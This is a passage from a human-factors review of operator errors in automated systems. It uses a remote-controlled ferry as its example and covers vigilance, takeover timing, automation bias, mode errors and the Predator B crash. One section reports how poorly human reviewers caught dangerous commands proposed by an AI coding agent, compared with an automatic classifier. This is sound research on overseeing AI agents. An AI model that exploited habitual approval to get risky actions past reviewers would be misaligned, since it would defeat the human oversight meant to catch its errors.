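Leaving the person a real decision seems to help. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while the pilot kept the final decision to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task this way than under full automation. A ferry designer could do the same by having the software propose a way round each boat and letting the operator decide whether to take it. This would slow the crossing, and an operator who approves many sensible proposals in a row may stop reading them.

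### Three explanations of poor monitoring

The oldest explanation is the vigilance decrement, a decline in the detection of rare signals as a watch goes on. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber and colleagues, 2019) describes two competing views of its cause. Peter Hancock blames features of typical laboratory displays that bore people and take away their sense of agency, and real workplaces need not share those features. Joel Warm and his colleagues held that automation makes the decrement more likely however good the display is, because it turns controllers into monitors. The ferry company should redesign the screens if Hancock is right, but it will also have to change the job if Warm is.

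Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed in 2002 that a person's attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands little. They tested this in a driving simulator at four levels of automation, giving drivers a second task on a display beside the road scene. They compared how many items drivers answered with how long they looked at them. Drivers answered fewer items per second of looking when the automation left them little to do. On this account, an operator with an easy shift has less attention available when the second boat appears, even if they are rested and looking straight at it.

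The third explanation is that people with nothing to do find something else to do. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), participants supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours. Software did the scheduling, sometimes imperfectly, and needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants spent almost half the time distracted. Over the session, they became less able to keep their attention on the task, yet they generally reacted faster to events generated by the system. This doesn't fit easily with the simple view that long watches make people slow.

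Among individual participants, the best performer spent most of the session with full or divided attention on the task. The second-best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the time, because he returned to the screen at regular intervals. Four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the session. Looking away is therefore an error only when it lasts longer than the time available to respond to a hazard, and the ferry operator has far less of that time than someone whose vehicles need help every twenty minutes.

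Evidence from cars favours the third explanation, though not decisively. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, comparing manual driving with systems that steer and control speed while the driver must keep watching. Drivers using the automation were more likely to look away from the road and take up other activities, but there was no significant difference in mental workload. If workload really stays the same, a shrinking capacity is not needed to explain why drivers look away. But workload is hard to measure, and the individual studies had mixed results. One found higher workload with automation and attributed it to the effort of supervising for a long time.

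The three explanations can all be true of the same operator, but they look different in a simulator. An operator with a vigilance decrement misses more boats late in the watch, even when looking at the right screen. If capacity has shrunk, performance should suffer whenever a quiet spell ends abruptly, including early in the shift. Self-chosen distraction is the easiest to see, because the operator has turned to a phone or a colleague. Investigators concluded that the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash had been distracted in this way.

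For remote ship operators, there is more theory than measurement. Ramos and colleagues mention a survey in which 92% of unmanned aircraft operators reported moderate to total boredom, and they expect the same problem in shore control centres. In *Adapting High Reliability Management Framework for Enhancing Resilience in Autonomous Ships*, Koo and Utne (2025) adopt a scheme in which complacency and inattention are the main danger when operation is calm and many options are available. Drawing on 15 journal articles, they recommend improving operator vigilance, but leave testing to future work.

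### What might keep an operator attentive

An obvious remedy is a regular reminder to look. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried to teach everyone the habit of the second-best performer by playing chimes at a rate that rose and fell over the session. Nine students each supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions, one with chimes and one without. Two researchers watched all eighteen videos and coded each student's attention as directed at the task, divided or elsewhere.

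The chimes had no significant effect on performance or attention, and average scores were slightly lower with them. Some students could not understand why a chime prompted them to look at a screen they were already looking at. But the experiment was a poor test of the chimes, because the students hardly needed help. They were distracted for only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in an earlier experiment, and most of them were not prone to boredom. They were also competing for a $250 gift card.

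Mkrtchyan and colleagues were somewhat encouraged by the most distracted student, who scored above the group average with chimes and below it without them. However, his own score was lower with the chimes than without. The session with chimes was his first, so practice may explain the difference, and one person's results cannot show whether the chimes help.

The same experiment is more informative about added tasks. The required work took up 2.1% of the students' time, but they spent 14.6% operating the interface, partly because they gave themselves jobs such as changing the search area. A ferry company could give the operator useful work of this kind, such as predicting where each boat will pass. This would keep the operator's eyes on the traffic, whereas paperwork would only replace one distraction with another. The experiment did not compare the two kinds of task, so the preference for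 traffic-related work is based on reasoning.

An attention monitor would use a camera to detect when the operator looks away, then sound an alert. An alert at every lapse would have interrupted the second-best performer in the study by Cummings and colleagues for about a third of the session, with almost nothing to gain, and operators mute alarms like that. A better rule would also consider traffic, so that the alert sounds if the operator looks away with a boat 150 metres off, but not in an empty harbour. *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2024) offers some evidence that a system could go further and detect a vulnerable operator before the automation fails.

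Adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between person and machine as conditions change, could use such a warning. In *Teaming with Technology*, a meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025, Johnson found that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance and safety. Reducing workload helps an operator who is handling three alarms, but one who has had nothing to do since lunch needs more work, so the ferry would have to hand some back.

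Changing operators every half-hour should help if detection declines steadily over a watch, but it will do little if people turn to their phones within minutes of a quiet spell starting. Each change also adds a handover at which someone may forget to mention the kayaks near the pier. HEART assigns prolonged inactivity only a small multiplier.

### Does more automation always make recovery worse?

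If passive watching leaves people out of the loop, they should recover less well from a machine's failures the more the machine does. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the main evidence, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens and others.

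The meta-analysis ranked systems by their degree of automation. A system ranks higher if it does more at a given stage of the work or reaches a later stage. Software that highlights a boat on the ferry operator's screen ranks low, software that also recommends a turn ranks higher, and software that makes the turn ranks higher still. The analysis measured association with Kendall's tau, which compares rank orders and runs from −1 to +1. At +1, every step up in automation goes with an increase in the outcome, and at −1, every step up goes with a decrease.

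| Outcome | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

The pattern fits the prediction, though the associations for workload and awareness are weak. The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments that moved from software that only analyses information to software that selects actions. In those experiments, the average rose to +0.68 for normal performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This result is the basis for the common advice to keep people involved in choosing actions.

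The −0.90 deserves less confidence than it usually gets. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and two of the meta-analysts had worked on both. Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that such results would apply to professionals doing complicated work. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they reanalysed four studies from nuclear control-room simulators. In one, from 2009, the automation took a plant from cold start-up to 50% power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. To find moments when a crew was out of the loop, the team combined measures of awareness and performance with simulator logs, video, interviews and input from an expert observer, who pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have lost track of the situation. They identified 17 probable cases. After experts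 had examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. The experiment also varied staffing, displays and scenario difficulty, so it did not test the effect of automation alone.

Jamieson and Skraaning's best-known result comes from an experiment in which licensed crews carried out procedures with different amounts of computer help. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports that situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. They found no effect on workload or on performance when something failed. The rise in awareness was borderline, with a p-value of 0.05 in the 2018 slides. Even so, the slides list six experiments with experienced operators or realistic simulators, and none of the five that measured awareness found a loss.

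Wickens and colleagues replied with several objections. The most important is that a valve failed to close in the crews' scenario, but the computer guiding them through the procedure kept working. More help may well be more useful when a valve fails, but the lumberjack effect is about people who have to manage after the help itself disappears or misleads them.

Wickens and colleagues also object to the nuclear study's method of measurement, in which operators were asked how important various plant readings were at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They also point to the small number of crews, eight in each condition, and to the operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems, which did follow the predicted pattern.

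Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so no amount of laboratory data can reliably predict how people will perform in a control room. However, not all control-room studies support this view. Tao (2021) tested highly automated emergency procedures for a nuclear plant and found good performance and less workload, but lower situation awareness.

The objection about the valve is the strongest argument on either side, and it matters for the ferry because a silent failure is a failure of the automation itself. The ferry's software also selects and carries out actions, and the operator usually works alone, whereas crewmates in a control room might notice a lapse. These conditions are closer to the laboratory experiments than to the nuclear one. An analyst should therefore assume that recovery will be worse than in manual steering until tests with trained ferry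 operators show otherwise. There is no good basis yet for saying how much worse.

### From a warning to a safe manoeuvre

To take over, a person must notice the hazard or the alert, understand the situation, decide what to do, and act. People often measure these steps together as a single takeover time, from the alert until the person has control.

Takeover times vary widely between drivers. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if the driver had been reading, and individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. If a system allows only the median time, half the takeovers will come late, so the slowest times matter most for safety.

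People take over faster when a situation is urgent, but not necessarily more safely. In a simulator experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, *Take Over!* (2013), some drivers got a warning five seconds before an obstacle and others got seven. Those with the shorter warning reacted sooner but generally drove worse, braking more and checking their mirrors less. They saved time by skipping part of the work of understanding the situation. A ferry operator can do the same by pressing the takeover button after two seconds and then driving forward, away from the second boat and into the path of the motorboat that the software had stopped for.

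Suppose a boat is 120 metres from the ferry and closing at 4 metres per second, so it will reach the ferry in 30 seconds. The ferry needs 12 seconds to get clear once the operator starts to steer, which leaves 18 seconds for everything before that. If the operator takes 5 seconds to notice the boat, 8 to understand the situation, 4 to decide and 2 to take control, the total is 19 seconds. The ferry gets clear a second too late, even though no single step took unreasonably long.

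An alert at 160 metres would give the operator 10 more seconds, which is more than most improvements in training could save. But many boats turn away after that point, so earlier alerts would also mean more unnecessary ones. The designer can limit these by giving an early visual cue and sounding an alarm only for boats that hold their course. The designer would need to test in the simulator whether operators notice the visual cue.

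Drivers' takeover times are probably shorter than an operator ashore would need. A driver sits in the vehicle, feels it brake and has only one vehicle to think about. An operator with three ferries must first find out which one is in trouble and then view its surroundings through cameras.

Operators' own judgement of whether they are ready is also a weak safeguard. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which drivers using automation overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond, but recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand. A ferry operator who felt ready could press an "I am ready" button on the screen without having found the second boat.

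For analysis it is better to time each stage separately, since the same late takeover can come from any of them.

| Stage | Error on the ferry | Trace in the log | Further evidence from a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Does not see the second boat | No input after the boat appears | Eye tracker records no glance at it |
| Understanding | Sees the boat but thinks the software is avoiding it | Opens the boat's details, then does nothing | When the scenario freezes, says that the ferry is giving way to both |
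| Deciding | Hesitates between reversing and going ahead | Takes control, then several seconds without a steering command | Afterwards, describes weighing two plans |
| Acting | Reverses too hard and has to correct | Thrust swings from one extreme to the other | Video shows large, abrupt joystick movements |

If the software requests a takeover, the analyst can measure the operator's response time from the alert. A silent failure produces no alert, and a log that starts with the operator's first action will make a very late takeover look prompt. The analyst then has to replay the camera and radar data, find the moment when an attentive operator could first have seen that the boat was a danger, and measure from there.

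## Errors from wrong beliefs about the machine: misplaced trust, mode confusion and lost skill

An operator can be wide awake and looking at the right screen and still do the wrong thing because they believe something false about the machine. They may think that the software has detected every boat, that the joystick controls the thrusters when the ferry is in a mode where it does not, or that they could still berth the ferry by hand after a year without practice. Shorter watches and earlier alerts will not correct these beliefs.

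### Relying too much and relying too little

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley call relying on automation too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse". Misuse leads people to monitor the automation poorly or make biased decisions. The paper also describes "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a task without considering the effect on the people who do the rest of the work.

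*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both misuse and disuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefits of automation. On the ferry, disuse might mean taking over for every sailing boat, although the software handles sailing boats better than a person watching through a camera. Each unnecessary takeover also creates another opportunity for error.

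An analyst needs a standard of comparison to say that an operator trusted software too much or too little. An operator who follows usually reliable software when it is wrong has misused it only if they had some reason to doubt it. To judge this, the analyst needs to know how reliable the software was in the conditions of the incident, such as rain at dusk with two boats approaching, and how well the operator could have judged the situation alone.

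Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for this information because they measure an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, found that the correlation between the two across people was on average quite low. In a simulator study of aviators by USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, self-reported trust was likewise not enough to predict who would use the automation. A ferry company would learn more by planting wrong suggestions in simulator sessions and counting how many of them its operators accept and how many correct suggestions they reject.

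### Complacency and automation bias

Misuse has two related causes, complacency and automation bias. Complacency is poor monitoring of a machine that the operator takes to be reliable. For example, an operator does not check the radar because the software has always been right. Automation bias is giving a machine's advice more weight than it deserves. An operator with this bias checks the radar, sees a boat that the software has not reported, and decides that it must be a false echo.

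Unlike boredom, complacency can be worst when the operator is busy. According to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, a review that draws on work by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, both complacency and automation bias tend to increase under high workload, when people often consciously decide to rely on a machine they know to be imperfect. An operator busy with alarms from two ferries may leave the third to its software because of the workload, which is a reasonable choice rather than a careless one.

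Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, for example by not taking over because no alarm sounded. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong prompt despite other evidence against it, for example by reversing because the software recommends it when the stern camera shows a kayak.

In the best-known experiment on commission errors, from 1992, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that wrongly advised shutting down the healthy engine. Although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, 75% of the pilots followed it. With a paper checklist, 25% made the same error.

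Doctors make similar errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drugs. The article predicts that language models will also lead to errors of commission, because their confident mistakes are easy to overlook.

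In a 2025 experiment, *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an automated aid gave participants correct advice on some trials and wrong advice on others. They followed the correct advice 74.6% of the time and the wrong advice 68% of the time. The gap would have been much wider if they could reliably tell good advice from bad. Participants who trusted the aid more tended to follow it more, with a correlation of 0.45, but trust explained only about 20% of the variation in compliance (0.45² ≈ 0.20).

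The two errors call for different changes to the ferry. The scheduled check for other boats at every stop helps prevent omissions because it does not depend on the software detecting the hazard. Commissions are easier to prevent if the operator can readily see evidence against the advice when it appears, so a recommendation to reverse should open the stern camera view.

### What false alarms and misses teach

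Operators also learn from the machine's mistakes, and what they learn depends on the kind of mistake. In research on alarms, compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means taking no action when it is silent. Leaving the building when a smoke detector goes off is compliance, and staying at your desk while it is quiet is reliance.

In 2006, Dixon and Wickens distinguished the effects of false alarms and misses in experiments with a simulated uncrewed aircraft. False alarms make people slower or less willing to respond to alarms, whereas misses make them check for themselves when no alarm has sounded. But a false alarm is usually more noticeable than a miss, so it was unclear whether people were responding to the kind of error or to how noticeable it was.

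In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made false alarms and misses equally conspicuous. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones with help from a collision-avoidance aid. Yamani (2025) describes the design in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*. The aid was either always right or 70% reliable, and the unreliable aid came in three versions, including one more prone to false alarms and one more prone to misses.

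Any unreliability lowered trust, and false alarms lowered it about as much as misses did. Trust grew during the experiment only when the aid was perfect. Participants still behaved as Dixon and Wickens had described, complying more with the miss-prone aid and relying more on the silence of the aid prone to false alarms. This difference in behaviour therefore cannot be due only to false alarms being more conspicuous. A questionnaire could also show the same low trust among operators who ignore alarms and operators who keep looking for boats that the software has missed.

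Yamani, a co-author of the experiment, says that error rates of about 30% are unrealistically high. They are also close to the point at which an aid stops being useful. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 paper, people may do worse with an aid than without one when its reliability is below a threshold of 70 to 75%. The effects would probably run in the same direction on a ferry, but their size may differ. The participants saw errors often enough to learn from them, whereas a ferry operator might see hundreds of false alarms and not a single miss in a year. Such an operator learns to doubt the alarm when it sounds and to trust it when it is silent, and so is poorly prepared for a failure that triggers no alarm.

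Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if danger is rare. Suppose 10,000 boats pass near the ferry in a season and 20 of them are on a collision course. The detector catches 19 of these and wrongly sounds for 1% of the others, or about 100 boats. The operator hears about 119 alarms, of which only 19, or 16%, are genuine. Raising the threshold would remove some false alarms, but the detector would probably miss another boat on a collision course.

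The operator may also carry distrust from one machine to another. In Jackson's (2026) master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, participants monitored two drones at once, and an unreliable drone reduced their trust in, and use of, a perfectly reliable one. An operator with three ferries, one of which has a faulty radar, may therefore start taking over from the other two as well. Repairing the radar would be a better remedy than telling the operator to have more confidence.

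### Mode errors and automation surprises

A mode is a state of the machine that determines how it responds to a command. In manual mode, pushing the ferry's joystick forward might increase thrust. In position-holding mode, the same push might move the ferry's holding point by only a metre. A mode error is an action that suits a mode other than the active one. An operator makes this error if they push the joystick to escape an approaching boat, thinking that the ferry is in manual mode when it is holding position.

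Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied mode confusion among airline pilots. They pointed out that modern automation can change mode without a command from the user, for example when it reaches a target or a limit. Someone used to simpler machines remembers the last mode they selected and assumes it is still active. The result can be an automation surprise, in which the machine does something unexpected and the user has to work out what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings wrote a chapter on these surprises in 1997.

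Suppose the radio link to the ferry drops out for five seconds, so the software switches to its "nearest quay" fallback. The link returns, the picture looks normal, and the ferry begins to turn. An operator who missed the change of mode may think the software is avoiding a boat, and look for it. They may also correct the course by hand and find that the ferry turns back. In both cases the operator is paying attention and reasoning sensibly from a false belief about the mode.

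### The Predator B crash near Nogales

Early on 25 April 2006, an uncrewed Predator B aircraft patrolling the US border crashed in Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. US Customs and Border Protection owned the aircraft, and its manufacturer, General Atomics, employed the pilot. The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Brief of Accident* (2007) traces the crash to the position of one lever.

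The ground control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew the aircraft from one, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. Each had a "condition lever" whose function depended on what the console was controlling.

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
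| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Aft | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the airflow | Closes the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle. At about 3:30 a.m., the pilot's console froze, and he decided to fly from the camera console. The checklist for changing consoles required him to turn on the stability system, set the ignition to "hot", and then match the lever on the new console to the lever on the old one. He did not use the checklist. He said that he checked the ignition and the stability system, but was in a hurry and did not match the levers.

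Control passed to the second console at 03:32:57, while that console's lever was in the middle position. The fuel valve closed, and four seconds later the display showed an engine-out warning. An alarm also sounded, but the station used the same tone for every warning, and the technician in the room thought it meant the satellite link had been lost. The pilot noticed the aircraft was losing height but did not know why.

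The crew then made matters worse by acting on a second false belief. If the aircraft lost its radio link, it was supposed to climb to 15,000 feet by itself and fly a stored route until the crew could reconnect. The crew shut down the ground transmitter to start this procedure, but the aircraft could not climb without engine power. It sank below the line of sight of the ground antenna, and further attempts to reconnect failed.

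The last data arrived at 03:35:03, about two minutes after the engine warning. During those two minutes, moving the lever forward might have saved the aircraft, because the automatic restart worked only with the lever in its forward range. To save its battery, the aircraft later switched off equipment, including the satellite system that its automatic ignition needed. When the pilot's former instructor came in, he said the controls were in the wrong position, but by then the crew had lost contact.

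This was not the usual kind of mode error, because the pilot never moved the lever. It was already in the right position for the camera, and the transfer changed what that position did. His experience had given him no habit that might have helped him notice the change. He had flown the older Predator A for 519 hours, but its console has no condition lever to match, and he had only 27 hours on the Predator B.

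Several checks that could have caught the mistake were missing:

- The checklist called for a pilot in each seat, and the agency expected the technician to act as co-pilot during a switch. The technician did not do so.
- The agency had allowed this pilot to fly only with an instructor in the control station. The instructor was in a hangar building nearby, and the pilot telephoned him.
- The pilot had not completed five training events, including handovers in the air, and his records listed no specific training in switching consoles.
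- The station's log recorded 16 console lockups since December, without explaining them. Two more had occurred just before take-off, and the technician had dealt with them by swapping circuit cards.
- Nothing in the console prevented a transfer while the levers disagreed.

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB named the skipped checklist and the absent instructor. The recommendations in its *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) went beyond these two failures, calling for changes to prevent accidental engine shutdowns, warnings ranked by urgency, better training in emergency procedures and a backup pilot. Preventing the shutdown is the most valuable of these, because a console that blocks control until its levers match would protect even a pilot who is in a hurry, alone and badly trained.

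The ferry company could have the same problem if it had two desks, each with its own joystick and thrust lever. An analyst should ask what happens if an operator transfers control of a moving ferry to a desk where the thrust lever is set to full astern.

### When approval becomes routine

A software agent that asks permission before each action reduces this danger only if the person actually judges each request. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of permission requests, according to the company's August 2026 announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The announcement adds that manual review "can become habitual".

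The 97% does not prove this, because most requests are for safe, routine commands that a careful reviewer would approve too. A better test gives reviewers commands they ought to refuse. Anthropic ran such a test, and the website Hyrax gives the results. The human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and did not get worse as the session went on.

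The drop from 17% to 5% in the share of dangerous commands caught fits the idea that repetition turns review into habit. But habit formed during the session can hardly explain why the testers missed about 83% of these commands early on. Perhaps the commands were hard to recognise as dangerous, or the testers assumed that the agent would not propose anything harmful. Shorter sessions might restore the 17%, but approval would still not be a strong safeguard.

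The testers' human error probability was 910/1,053, or 0.86. An analyst who assumed that a human reviewer misses one dangerous action in a hundred would underestimate the error rate by a factor of 86 in this setting. Adding the reviewer to the classifier doesn't help much either. The classifier let 116 commands through. If people caught 13.6% of those, about 100 would remain, and people may catch a smaller share of the commands that the classifier missed.

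Anthropic used these figures to justify making automatic approval the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The figures also come from programming, where a single task can generate dozens of requests. A ferry operator who approves three course changes an hour may judge each one more carefully.

Users also choose to stop approving individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) attributes the rise to gradually growing trust, but adds that part of it may come from users changing a default they never wanted. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They supervise it instead of approving each action, so they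 risk noticing a problem too late.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests, though some of those rejections probably happen only because the user wanted something else. Even so, a designer would do well to have the system ask for approval of a whole plan and of the few actions that nobody can undo. For the ferry, this might mean approving a route round two boats once, instead of confirming each change of speed along it.

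### Does skill fade when the machine does the work?

Operators may also misjudge their own ability. The most widely discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection system at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether doctors used the system. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

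Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Budzyń and colleagues explain the rise by a suspension of Poland's screening programme, which freed the centres to take patients from waiting lists. This could also have changed the mix of patients. Zhou (2025),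 in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they do much of the inspection. A busier schedule could easily have shortened that time.

One result in the study strengthens this objection. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the earlier 28.4% without AI, although that difference was not statistically significant. Loss of unaided skill alone would not obviously lower detection with AI, but a heavier workload could lower it both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because exposure to AI had already made the doctors in the comparison groups worse.

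Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of more than 27 years. The doctors may still have had the skill but searched less carefully because they had grown used to prompts. In a letter responding to the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less and turn their attention to others. Budzyń and colleagues reply that their study generates a hypothesis, and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

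By contrast, a longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline in detection without AI. It followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years and analysed 4,712 matched patients, half of them examined with AI. Doctors who were good at detection without AI to begin with maintained a higher rate. But a published letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that in the same data, the rate of invasive cancers found without AI was more than double the rate with it. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones.

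Large gains in performance with a machine do not rule out a loss of skill without it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies in US veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9% at centres that received AI devices and fell slightly elsewhere, but the rise reflects performance with the device available. An accompanying editorial warned that the device might hide gaps in trainees' skill until someone took it away.

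Randomised experiments provide stronger evidence of cause, though for a different effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved performance, but once it was removed, the people who had used it did worse and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that they had come to expect immediate answers. People can make less effort in this way without losing an established skill.

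These studies make it likely that people can perform worse when a machine's help disappears, but they leave open how often the cause is fading skill rather than surprise. Both causes matter for a takeover, but they need different remedies. A ferry company could distinguish them by warning operators that the software will be off for a whole simulator session. If they berth well at once, they still have the skill, and the danger lies in sudden takeovers. If they improve only after several sessions, they have lost skill and need regular practice. Operators who join the company without ever having steered a ferry have no skill to lose, so comparing their scores with their own earlier ones would not reveal that they lack it.

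### Testing the remedies

Training, the usual remedy for misplaced trust, addresses only part of the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. Researchers most often propose changes to design or working practice, but the evidence for these remedies is limited.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend interfaces that show how certain the system is and what it bases its prompts on. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested a simpler form, telling some participants how often a mine detector gave false alarms. A change in the false-alarm rate had a significant effect on those who had not been told, which is a reason to tell operators these rates. But an interface can show uncertainty only about what the system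 has detected, so it can't show a confidence percentage for a boat that the ferry's camera has missed.

Explanations can help people check advice, but they can also make bad advice more convincing. In the transparency experiment reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants accepted 68% of wrong advice, although this average does not isolate the effect of the explanations. An explanation is probably most useful when the operator can compare it with something else, such as a live camera picture. An operator could easily accept the message "giving way to motorboat" without noticing that the software has missed a second boat. If the software also outlines every boat it is tracking on the camera picture, the operator can see at a glance that the second boat has no outline.

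A mode display should show the current mode where the operator is already looking, and announce any change that the operator did not command. Showing what the next push of the joystick will do also helps. The evidence for this comes mostly from accidents like Nogales, not from controlled comparisons. Operators can easily overlook a label in an emergency, so where possible, designers should remove a control's conflicting meanings instead of labelling them.

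Practice without the machine is the natural remedy for fading skill, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling it and separately auditing performance with and without AI. Nobody has yet established how much practice is enough. In medicine, switching off a useful system may harm patients. The ferry company can avoid that kind of risk by using a simulator, provided the exercises include sudden takeovers as well as calm, planned berthing.

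In the table below, the remedies for mode error and for conflicting desk controls are based mainly on evidence from accidents, and most of the others on reasoning about how the error arises.

| Error | Mechanism | Warning sign on the ferry | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission through complacency | Long reliable service makes checking seem pointless | Operator checks the radar only after an alarm | Fixed checks that need no alarm, planted silent failures in the simulator |
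| Commission through automation bias | Accepting advice takes less effort than testing it | Operator accepts planted wrong advice almost as often as correct advice | Show the contradictory evidence beside the advice |
| Ignored alarm | Frequent false alarms reduce compliance | Operator dismisses alarms within a second or two | Fewer false alarms, published false-alarm rates |
| Unnecessary takeover | Distrust spreads from one faulty ferry to the others | Takeovers rise on ferries with no faults | Repair the faulty ferry or take it out of service |
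| Mode error | The same control does different things in different modes | Operator repeats a command that has no visible effect | Give each control one meaning, show the active mode |
| Automation surprise | The software changes mode without a command | Operator asks colleagues why the ferry is turning | Announce each change of mode and its reason |
| Transfer with mismatched controls | A lever's old position gains a new meaning | Operators switch desks from memory | Block the transfer until the controls match |
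| Routine approval | Repeated harmless requests turn review into habit | Approval times shrink as the shift goes on | Ask about plans and irreversible actions only, block known dangers automatically |
| Poor manual control | Lack of practice, or less effort after getting used to help | Scores fall in sessions without the software | Regular practice without it, including sudden takeovers |

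## Errors made by teams of people and machines

A team error is one that a team makes together, or that one member makes and the others fail to detect, point out or correct. If an operator mistakes the ferry's mode, for example, a colleague who notices and speaks up in time can prevent harm. The ferry's team consists of the operator, any colleagues ashore and the software, although people dispute whether a machine can be a teammate in the full sense.

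*Team Errors in Air Traffic Control* (Lu, Zhou and Zhou, 2009) classed 31% of the errors in a voluntary reporting system as team errors. The figure is rough because controllers can't report errors nobody noticed and may not bother to report ones a colleague corrected immediately.

### Sasou and Reason's taxonomy

Lu and colleagues used a taxonomy that Kunihide Sasou and James Reason published in 1999. It covers how an error arises and how the rest of the team fails to recover from it.

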